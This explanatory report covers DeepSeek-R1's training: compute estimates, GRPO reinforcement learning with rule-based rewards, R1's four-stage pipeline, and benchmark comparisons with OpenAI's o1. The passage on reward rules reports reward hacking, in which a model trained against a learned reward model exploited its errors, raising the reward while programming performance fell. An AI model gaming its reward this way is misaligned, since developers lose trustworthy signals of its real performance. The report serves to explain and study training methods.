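# Reinforcement-Learning Compute and the Reasoning Gains of DeepSeek-R1

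## DeepSeek-R1 and the counting of training compute

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It belongs to the first generation of "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before giving an answer. DeepSeek built it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, an unfinished general-purpose model that the company had also turned into the chat model DeepSeek-V3 a few weeks earlier. To make R1, DeepSeek mainly had the base model attempt problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and rewarded correct answers.

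V3 and R1 therefore share almost all of their training. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the additional steps took 147,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), about 5 percent of what V3 had taken. Yet R1 is far better at reasoning. During the training of R1-Zero, a related experimental model, accuracy on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Outsiders often judge what a company's models can do by the computation, or compute, used to train them. Someone who knew only the totals for V3 and R1 would have thought the two models nearly equal in ability.

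### The models in order of release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced its o1 model before DeepSeek-R1 appeared. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September 2024, and users could try an early version, o1-preview, the same day. OpenAI had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. Its charts showed that accuracy on contest problems rose with more of this training, and also when the model spent longer on each question. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute the training had used. The amount was still unknown in May 2025, when *How far can reasoning models scale*, from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind AI models, reviewed the public evidence.

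DeepSeek followed within months. Its release notes list R1-Lite, a preview of its reasoning work, on 20 November 2024, V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek released R1-Zero alongside R1 and let anyone download both. Epoch AI judged R1's benchmark scores to be very similar to o1's.

DeepSeek released V3 before R1, but according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used an R1-series model to help with the last stage of training V3's chat version. That version had therefore already picked up some of R1's reasoning ability, so comparing the two directly probably understates what reinforcement learning added.

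Newer models have since overtaken all of these. DeepSeek released V3.1 and V3.2 in 2025 and a preview of V4 in April 2026. By August 2026 the company was trying to regain ground on its Chinese rivals with the official version of V4 Pro, as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) reported. R1 remains of interest because DeepSeek published the method, the GPU-hours and the base model's size, so readers can calculate its training compute.

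### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. To process a token, a computer multiplies a list of numbers representing the token by these weights, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to improve these probabilities.

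Most of the adjustment to a model's weights happens in pretraining. The model predicts each next token in passages from a huge body of text, and after each batch an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more likely. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The result, called a base model, can plausibly continue almost any text, including a half-written proof, but it has not practised answering questions as an assistant would.

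Everything after that is post-training, which usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate curated examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives a score for each, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score often comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. DeepSeek-V3 is V3-Base after both steps.

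For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the examples and applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, using fixed rules to compute the scores. This is called reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known solution. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the model's code against prepared tests. Each complete attempt that the model writes for scoring is called a rollout. Apart from a rule about layout, the score does not depend on how the model reached its answer, so the model can find its own method. This training needs problems with checkable answers, which rules out tasks such as essay writing. R1 itself had a longer training sequence that alternated reinforcement learning with curated examples.

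V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which greatly affects the calculation of its training compute. In a conventional, "dense" model, every token passes through all the weights. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an account of the V3 and R1 hardware for general readers, explains that each mixture-of-experts layer contains a group of separate networks, the experts, and a routing module that learns which of them to use for a given input. In V3, the router picks eight experts for each token, and one more expert handles every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them, called the active parameters. The rest take up memory but require no computation for that token. R1-Zero and R1 have the same design and parameter counts.

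### Six operations for training, two for generation

Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP when it runs for a week at 312 trillion FLOP per second.

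Researchers can estimate a language model's training compute without logging every operation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the now-standard rule that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. The appendix of *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, derives this rule briefly. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass then makes two calculations. It finds how the prediction error depends on each weight, so that the algorithm can correct the weight, and how the error depends on each weight's input, so that the algorithm can work out corrections for earlier layers. Each calculation takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6.

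Generating text requires no backward pass, so each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, or 74 billion FLOP for V3 and R1. An answer of 10,000 tokens, a length that reasoning models can easily reach, takes 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates rollouts and is then trained on them. A token that goes through both stages takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter, before any extra passes that a particular algorithm requires.

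The rule leaves out attention, the mechanism by which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, so the omission is small for the fairly short passages used in pretraining and larger for long chains of reasoning. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's paper on its hardware, reports the training compute of four models on passages of 4,096 tokens. These figures show how accurate the rule is at that length.

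| Model | Active parameters | Rule of 6 (billion FLOP per token) | Zhao and colleagues (billion FLOP per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 126 | 155 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 222 | 250 |
| Qwen 72B (dense) | 72 billion | 432 | 394 |
| Llama 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 2,430 | 2,448 |

The rule's estimates are within a fifth of the published figure in every case, and within about a tenth for V3. The last column also shows the savings from the mixture-of-experts design. V3 has more total parameters than Llama 405B but takes about a tenth as much compute per token to train.

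### The total for DeepSeek-V3

With N for the active parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the estimate for a whole pretraining run is C ≈ 6 × N × D. For V3 this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The easiest mistake is to use the wrong parameter count for N. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for AI developers give the same formula for dense models, but define N as the total number of parameters. Using V3's total of 671 billion gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times the correct figure.

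Other estimates are similar. Multiplying Zhao and colleagues' 250 billion FLOP per token by 14.8 trillion tokens gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI uses a round figure of 3 × 10^24, and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9 × 10^24 using its own scaling formulas. The Commission allows developers a 30 percent error when they estimate their own training compute, and these estimates differ by less than that.

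Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.66 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 2.79 million for the whole run, all on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip for the Chinese market. DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips, so pretraining would have lasted about 54 days. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the whole run cost roughly $5.6 million, the figure that made V3 famous. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs.

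To turn chip time into FLOP, the Commission's guidelines multiply the number of chips, the time in seconds, the peak speed of a chip, and the utilization, which is the share of that peak the work actually achieves. Outsiders usually have to guess the utilization, but for V3 it can be calculated from the other figures. If 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP took 2.66 million GPU-hours, each chip averaged about 340 trillion FLOP per second. The guidelines put the peak of an H100 at 989 trillion, and the H800 has the same peak in 16-bit arithmetic, so utilization was about 35 percent. Epoch AI gives 30 to 40 percent as the normal range for large training runs. DeepSeek did part of the work in a less precise 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, and utilization measured against that peak would be nearer 17 percent. The two ways of counting are still consistent, and V3's low cost can be explained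 by its having few active parameters for its size and by DeepSeek using its chips about as well as other developers use theirs.

GPU-hours and FLOP do not always track each other this well. A model generates text one token at a time, and the chip spends much of the time waiting for data from memory, a bottleneck that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail. An hour of generation therefore tends to yield fewer FLOP than an hour of pretraining. Because reinforcement learning involves so much generation, 5 percent of GPU-hours may not be 5 percent of FLOP.

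### Why outsiders estimate capability from compute

Governments would prefer to regulate AI by what it can do, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that they often learn this only after a company has trained or even deployed a model. Compute can be estimated before training starts, from the chips and time a company plans to use. Compute also helps predict performance. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. By their fit, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, provided the developer divides it well between model size and data. Lower loss tends to bring better capabilities. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate, that it rises with the money a company spends, and that a cloud provider can confirm it without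 seeing the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls compute by far the most common measure for thresholds in AI policy. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, about three times the compute used to pretrain V3.

People already disagreed about which compute to count before R1. The AI Act also counts compute used after pretraining. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. But the known scaling laws related performance to pretraining compute, and they saw no empirical basis for a limit that also counted post-training compute.

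## How reinforcement learning trained R1-Zero and R1

Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining rested partly on the small size of most fine-tuning runs. R1-Zero's post-training was of a different kind. DeepSeek repeated one procedure 10,400 times. Each time, the model wrote hundreds of answers, programs marked them, and an algorithm adjusted the weights. The company first described this in the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature that September, gave a fuller account and, together with its long supplement, most of the settings.

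### One training step

A training step begins with questions that have checkable answers, such as competition problems. DeepSeek's software places each question in a fixed template, a few sentences describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. The template includes an instruction to write the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another, but no advice on how to reason, because DeepSeek wanted to observe what the model would do without any.

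The model then writes 16 rollouts for the question. They differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. Checking programs score each rollout. The software subtracts the average score for the question from each rollout's score and rescales the difference to get the rollout's advantage. The algorithm then changes the model's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

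Each update used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 512 rollouts. For efficiency, DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 rollouts at once, split them at random into 16 batches, and made one update with each batch. By the sixteenth batch, the weights had changed 15 times since the model wrote the rollouts, so the algorithm had to allow for this mismatch.

The supplement describes four software modules. In the rollout module, many copies of the model write answers in parallel, and guessing several tokens ahead shortens the wait for the longest answers. The inference module runs a second, frozen model over each finished answer, for a purpose explained with the formula. A third module runs the checking programs, which can be slow, so DeepSeek ran them while other modules were busy. The training module computes the update. Between phases, the software moves models out of the GPUs'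 memory to make room for the next phase.

### What the model learns from a group

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model solves a problem in 4 of its 16 rollouts. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The 16 advantages add up to zero, as they do in every group.

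| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Mean score | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | none |

A lone correct rollout on a hard problem has a strong effect on training, and so does a lone incorrect one on an easy problem. If all 16 rollouts are right or all 16 are wrong, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the question, even though generating the answers took as much compute as for any other question. Training therefore depends on questions that the model can solve some of the time. Some later projects discard groups with uniform results. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, used DAPO, a variant of the algorithm that keeps only groups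 with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout.

### The GRPO objective

The algorithm that turns advantages into weight changes is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training.) DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. For each question, GRPO tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

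J = (1/G) × Σ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × Dᵢ ]

The sum runs over the G rollouts in the group, so G is 16 here. The three quantities inside it are

ρᵢ = π(oᵢ) / π_old(oᵢ)

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Dᵢ = π_ref(oᵢ) / π(oᵢ) − log[ π_ref(oᵢ) / π(oᵢ) ] − 1

Here oᵢ is a rollout and rᵢ is its score. π(oᵢ) is the probability that the current model would generate this rollout in reply to the question. π_old(oᵢ) is the same probability for the model as it was when it generated the rollout, and π_ref(oᵢ) is the same probability for a frozen copy called the reference model.

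The probability ratio, ρ, measures how much the rollout's probability has changed since the model generated it, and it starts at 1. The algorithm can increase J by making the rollout more probable, which raises ρ, when the advantage A is positive, or less probable, which lowers ρ, when A is negative.

Clipping limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the model. Once a correct rollout has become more than 1 + ε times as probable as before, the clipped term stops growing and the rollout no longer affects the update. A wrong rollout drops out once it has become less than 1 − ε times as probable. A common choice for ε is 0.2, which allows ratios of new to old probability between 0.8 and 1.2. For R1's first round of reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues set ε to 10. The lower limit is then −9, which never applies because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative, so only correct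 rollouts that have become more than 11 times as probable drop out. They explain that a low ε cuts off the learning signal for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

The limit may be so loose partly because the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token in a 1,000-token answer becomes 0.1 percent more probable, the answer becomes 2.7 times as probable. A limit of 1.2 would rule out even that small change. *DeepSeekMath* computes the ratio separately for each token, so a margin of 0.2 allows much larger changes.

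The last term, β × D, penalizes the current model for drifting away from the reference model. D estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. D is zero when the two models give the rollout the same probability and positive otherwise. If the current model finds the rollout half as probable as the reference model does, D is 2 − log 2 − 1 = 0.31. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 for R1-Zero, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, so the penalty in this example would be only 0.0003, while advantages are around 1.

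DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty discouraged R1-Zero from diverging from V3-Base only for the first 400 steps, and after that from increasingly recent versions of itself. According to the supplement, a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and DeepSeek wanted to allow exploration while keeping training stable.

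Other researchers have dropped the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that it mainly serves to keep a model's output close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate. A program that compares answers with a known solution is equally accurate on any text, and removing the reference model saves memory and computation. The effect on performance is less clear. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that accuracy neither rose nor fell steadily as β, the penalty's weight, increased. It also found that larger groups improved accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, but required more computation.

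### Doing without a value model

GRPO simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, and keeps its probability ratio and clipping. The two differ in how they measure whether an answer was better than expected. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward an unfinished answer will eventually earn. GRPO instead uses the average score of all the answers in the group, including the one being evaluated.

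The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train for long reasoning. The reward arrives only at the end of the answer, and a reasoning model may reverse its earlier conclusions, so the first half of a rollout does not predict the result well. PPO also applies its KL penalty to each token as part of the reward. These penalties add up and may discourage long answers, whereas GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward.

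DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active. With one PPO setting at its usual value of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. When DeepSeek raised the setting to 1.0, PPO nearly matched GRPO. This is a single test on a small model, but it suggests that GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less compute and tuning, not that it reaches results PPO cannot.

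GRPO was nearly a year old when R1 appeared, and its first results were modest. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. That model generated 64 rollouts per question, of at most 1,024 tokens each, and a learned reward model scored them. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a far larger base model, allowed rollouts up to 32 times as long, and replaced the reward model with rules, so GRPO alone cannot account for R1-Zero's much larger gain.

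### Rewards from rules

DeepSeek scored each R1-Zero response by adding two rewards with equal weight: an accuracy reward for a correct final answer and a format reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Once all 16 rollouts in a group follow the format, the format reward raises every score by the same amount, so it cancels out when the software subtracts the group's mean, and only accuracy still affects how the rollouts compare.

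The supplement lists four kinds of reasoning question:

- 26,000 mathematics problems, from school exams to international olympiads. The model has to give a number, an expression or an equation. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.
- 17,000 programming problems, similar to those in algorithm contests. The supplement also describes 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, taken from real reports on the code-sharing site GitHub and checked with the projects' own tests.
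- 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, nearly half of them in chemistry.
- 15,000 logic problems, including brain teasers, ciphers and puzzles that DeepSeek generated by program.

The multiple-choice questions have four to eight options, so a random guess earns the full accuracy reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. The reward is therefore a noisier signal for these questions than for mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

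DeepSeek decided against using a learned reward model for reasoning tasks, although chat models are usually trained with one. The reason was reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what the developer wanted. A learned reward model makes errors, and the model being trained can learn to exploit them over thousands of steps. DeepSeek saw this happen when it trained with a reward model for helpfulness, as the reward kept rising while performance on programming-contest problems fell. Retraining the reward model to fix such errors would have taken more compute and complicated the process.

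The company also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it was difficult to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and the network judging them was again open to reward hacking. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program used to explore possible moves in the board game Go. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and DeepSeek could not train a value model good enough to guide the search.

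### R1-Zero's settings and faults

Guo and colleagues published these settings for R1-Zero:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Questions per step | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 16 |
| Rollouts per step | 512 |
| Maximum rollout length | 32,768 tokens; 65,536 after step 8,200 |
| Total steps | 10,400 |
| Learning rate (size of each weight change) | 3 × 10^−6 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.001 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 |

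The whole run therefore took about 5.3 million rollouts. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, accuracy and answer length jumped. Presumably the old limit had been cutting off some attempts before they reached an answer.

The reported number of passes through the data does not match the number of questions in the supplement. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions, counting repeats. Guo and colleagues describe this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. The four categories in the supplement contain only 80,000, or 88,000 if that total excludes the bug-fixing tasks. R1-Zero may have used a larger collection than the one in the supplement, or one of the figures may be wrong. This discrepancy does not affect the number of rollouts.

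R1-Zero was good at reasoning but awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, which DeepSeek attributes to the base model's training on both languages. Its text was hard to read and often lacked formatting, and after the reasoning it gave only an answer, with no explanation for the user. Its reward did not penalize any of this. It was also weak outside the subjects covered by its reinforcement learning. On IF-Eval, a test of following instructions about the form of an answer, it scored 46.6 percent, compared with 86.1 percent for the chat model V3.

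### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek built R1 to keep the reasoning and remove these faults, starting again from V3-Base.

The first stage, the "cold start", was fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples. Most of the raw material came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek had it answer a varied set of questions several times each, kept the attempts that were correct and readable, and had V3 clean them up and translate any passages that weren't in the question's language. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then produced more in the same style, and people checked the results. This is why R1 tends to write "I" when it reasons, where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. DeepSeek warns in the supplement that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that it reflects design choices and isn't a sign of human-like intelligence.

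The second stage was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with nearly the same settings as for R1-Zero. DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, consistency stayed stable with this reward, whereas the model increasingly mixed languages during training without it. The reward left accuracy in mathematics about the same and slightly lowered accuracy in programming, which DeepSeek accepted to make the output more readable. Guo and colleagues do not report the number of steps for this stage.

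For the third stage, DeepSeek used the resulting model to write a much larger set of examples. The model answered each question several times, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers that did not mix languages or contain long paragraphs. Where no rule could check an answer, V3 compared it with the reference solution. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, many of them from V3's fine-tuning data. The final set had 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Mathematics made up almost half of the examples and programming about a quarter.

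DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on this set for about two passes, rather than continuing from the model that had just gone through reinforcement learning. R1 therefore does not include the weights from the second stage, and the gains from that stage reached it only through the text of the examples.

The fourth stage was another round of reinforcement learning, with 1,700 steps. DeepSeek still used rules to score reasoning problems, but used two learned reward models for general requests. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared. The safety model scored the entire response, and DeepSeek trained it on 106,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used general requests and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps. *Reinforcement Learning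 for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, argues that learned rewards were workable at this stage only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage on benchmarks that included AIME and AlpacaEval 2.0. AIME is the American school mathematics contest on which R1-Zero had improved so much. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often another language model picks the tested model's answers over a baseline's.

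| Model | Latest stage | AIME 2024 (%) | IF-Eval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold start | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reasoning reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 804,745 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

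The cold start made the model much better at following instructions but left it well behind R1-Zero in mathematics. Reinforcement learning recovered most of that loss. The final stage greatly improved the answers to general requests but barely changed the AIME score. Overall, the longer pipeline mostly made an already capable reasoner pleasant to use. R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it did worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 against 88.1 percent) and on a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.8 percent). Programming was the exception among the reasoning subjects, with R1 rated 2,029 on the contest site Codeforces against 1,444 for R1-Zero.

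### Two biases in GRPO

Two months after R1's release, Liu and colleagues pointed out that two divisions in GRPO keep it from exactly maximizing the average reward. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and the version in *DeepSeekMath* also divides each rollout's contribution by its length in tokens.

Subtracting the mean makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. If every possible answer received the same score, the algorithm would push all their probabilities up at once, but probabilities must add up to 1, so the pushes would cancel on average. For the same reason, subtracting a constant from every score has no effect on the average update. (The group's mean includes the rollout's own score, but this only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, 15/16 for a group of 16.) Dividing gives some rollouts or questions more weight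 than others, because the divisor varies between them.

Dividing by length penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. In the example with 4 correct rollouts out of 16, each wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.58. Each token receives a push of −0.00058 if the rollout is 1,000 tokens long, and a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long. This encourages longer answers when the model is failing. Among correct answers, shorter ones get the stronger push per token. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that training only on correct rollouts therefore favours short answers, and training only on wrong ones favours long answers.

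Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. With 8 correct rollouts out of 16, the standard deviation is 0.5; with 1 or 15 it is 0.242, so GRPO magnifies the differences in score about twice as much. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) states the effect exactly. If p is the model's chance of solving a question, GRPO with large groups and no clipping maximizes 2 × arcsin(√p) when it should maximize p. On that scale, an improvement from 1 to 2 percent, or from 98 to 99 percent, is worth about four times as much as one from 50 to 51 percent. A developer might want to emphasize hard questions, but the reason to give the same emphasis to questions the model has nearly mastered is less obvious.

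Liu and colleagues' correction, which they named Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. The advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25, and a fixed constant, such as the maximum length, replaces each rollout's own length. They compared the two versions on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Under both, answers grew longer as the reward rose, but only GRPO's answers kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Wrong answers in particular were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, while accuracy held up. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the correction makes the updates noisier. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* repeated its own experiments with the corrected version and found the same trends in performance, which also suggests that the length bias affects the length of answers more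 than their quality. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO to developers whose models write longer answers without becoming more accurate.

DAPO also drops the division by each rollout's own length, averaging over all the tokens in a group instead. Yet *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* reports that it produced longer answers than GRPO, with no consistent gain in accuracy. DAPO differs from GRPO in other ways too, so this result does not refute Liu and colleagues, but it shows that answer length depends on more than this division.

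It is unclear how much of this applies to R1-Zero, whose answers also grew much longer during training. The formula in both versions of the R1 paper includes the division by the standard deviation, so the bias towards very easy and very hard questions was probably present. The formula does not include the division by length, but DeepSeek's code may have. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO programs they examined divided by length, although the PPO objective as they define it does not. They suspect the practice carried over from pretraining, where every passage has the same length and the division makes no difference. If DeepSeek's code also divided by length, some of the growth in R1-Zero's answers came from wrong attempts that became longer because length reduced the penalty.

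## How far the training moved R1 towards o1

DeepSeek presented R1 as comparable in reasoning to the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. DeepSeek's figures for mathematics and programming contests support this. R1 was well behind o1 at recalling facts and editing code, and o1's best score on a set of unpublished puzzles was more than twice R1's.

### Scores on five benchmarks

Five benchmarks cover most of the ground:

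- **AIME 2024** has 30 problems, from the two papers of that year's contest. Every answer is a whole number, which a program compares with the solution.
- **MATH-500** has 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty. Most are easier than those in AIME.
- **GPQA Diamond** has multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, at the level of a doctoral student.
- **Codeforces** is the programming-contest site. DeepSeek gave the models the problems from ten contests, ran their programs against test cases written by experts, and worked out the rating a human with the same results would have.
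- **SWE-bench Verified** has real bug reports from open-source software projects. The model has to change the project's code so that its tests pass.

The scores below come from the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. All are percentages except the Codeforces ratings. The last column gives R1's gain over V3 as a share of the gap between V3 and o1.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 | Share of gap closed |
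|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 102% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 115% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 | 75% |
| Codeforces | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 104% |

R1 closed nearly all of the gap between V3 and o1 on four of the five benchmarks. The Codeforces result is the most striking. On the usual scale for such ratings, R1's 895-point lead over V3 means that it would beat V3 about 99 times in 100, while o1 would beat R1 only about 55 times in 100. The SWE-bench result means much less, because V3 was already only 7 points behind o1. On GPQA Diamond, R1-Zero matched o1, but R1's longer training sequence lowered the score by about 4 points.

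Small differences in this table are not reliable. DeepSeek had its models answer each question 64 times for AIME and GPQA and 16 times for MATH-500 and Codeforces, then averaged the results. This average, called pass@1, reduces the effect of luck on a single attempt, but it can't make up for a small number of questions. AIME has 30 problems here, each worth 3.3 points, so R1's lead of 0.6 points over o1 is about a fifth of a problem. If those problems are a random sample of possible contest problems, the standard error of a score near 80 percent could be as large as 7 points.

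DeepSeek took the figures in the o1 column from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China. The other columns have a different source, so the prompts and the number of attempts may have differed.

### Which training raised which scores

The V3 in the table is the finished chat model. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning began from V3-Base, which solved 15.6 percent of the AIME problems. R1-Zero gained 62 points over V3-Base, compared with the 41 points between V3 and R1. DeepSeek's comparison does not include V3-Base scores for the other four benchmarks.

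The January 2025 version of the paper gives R1-Zero a final AIME score of 71.0 percent, while Guo and colleagues give 77.9. The most likely reason is that the second figure comes from later in the run, after the jump in accuracy at step 8,200. The GPQA score also rose, from 73.3 to 75.8. The MATH-500 and Codeforces scores are the same in both versions, so DeepSeek may have rerun only some of the tests.

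Most of R1-Zero's improvement was on hard problems. On MATH, its accuracy at the three easiest levels quickly reached 90 to 95 percent and stayed there. At level 4 it rose from about 78 to 95 percent over the whole run, and at level 5 from about 55 to 90 percent.

In the AIME scores given earlier, the cold start had a surprisingly large effect, taking V3-Base from 15.6 to 59.0 percent. It used only a few thousand examples, but most of them came from R1-Zero, so the compute behind them includes R1-Zero's long reinforcement-learning run. R1's second stage added 15 points, and the last two together added 6.

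Programming followed a different path. LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests and sorts them by difficulty, and DeepSeek gives the percentage solved after each stage:

| Difficulty | R1-Zero | After cold start | After reasoning RL | After second fine-tuning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.1 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 58.8 | 73.3 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
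| Hard | 17.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.4 |

Here the cold start alone beat R1-Zero, by 15 points on medium problems. The reasoning stage then added 7 to 8 points on medium and hard problems, and the later stages added little. The reasoning stage therefore gave a clear gain in both subjects.

### Where the gain was small

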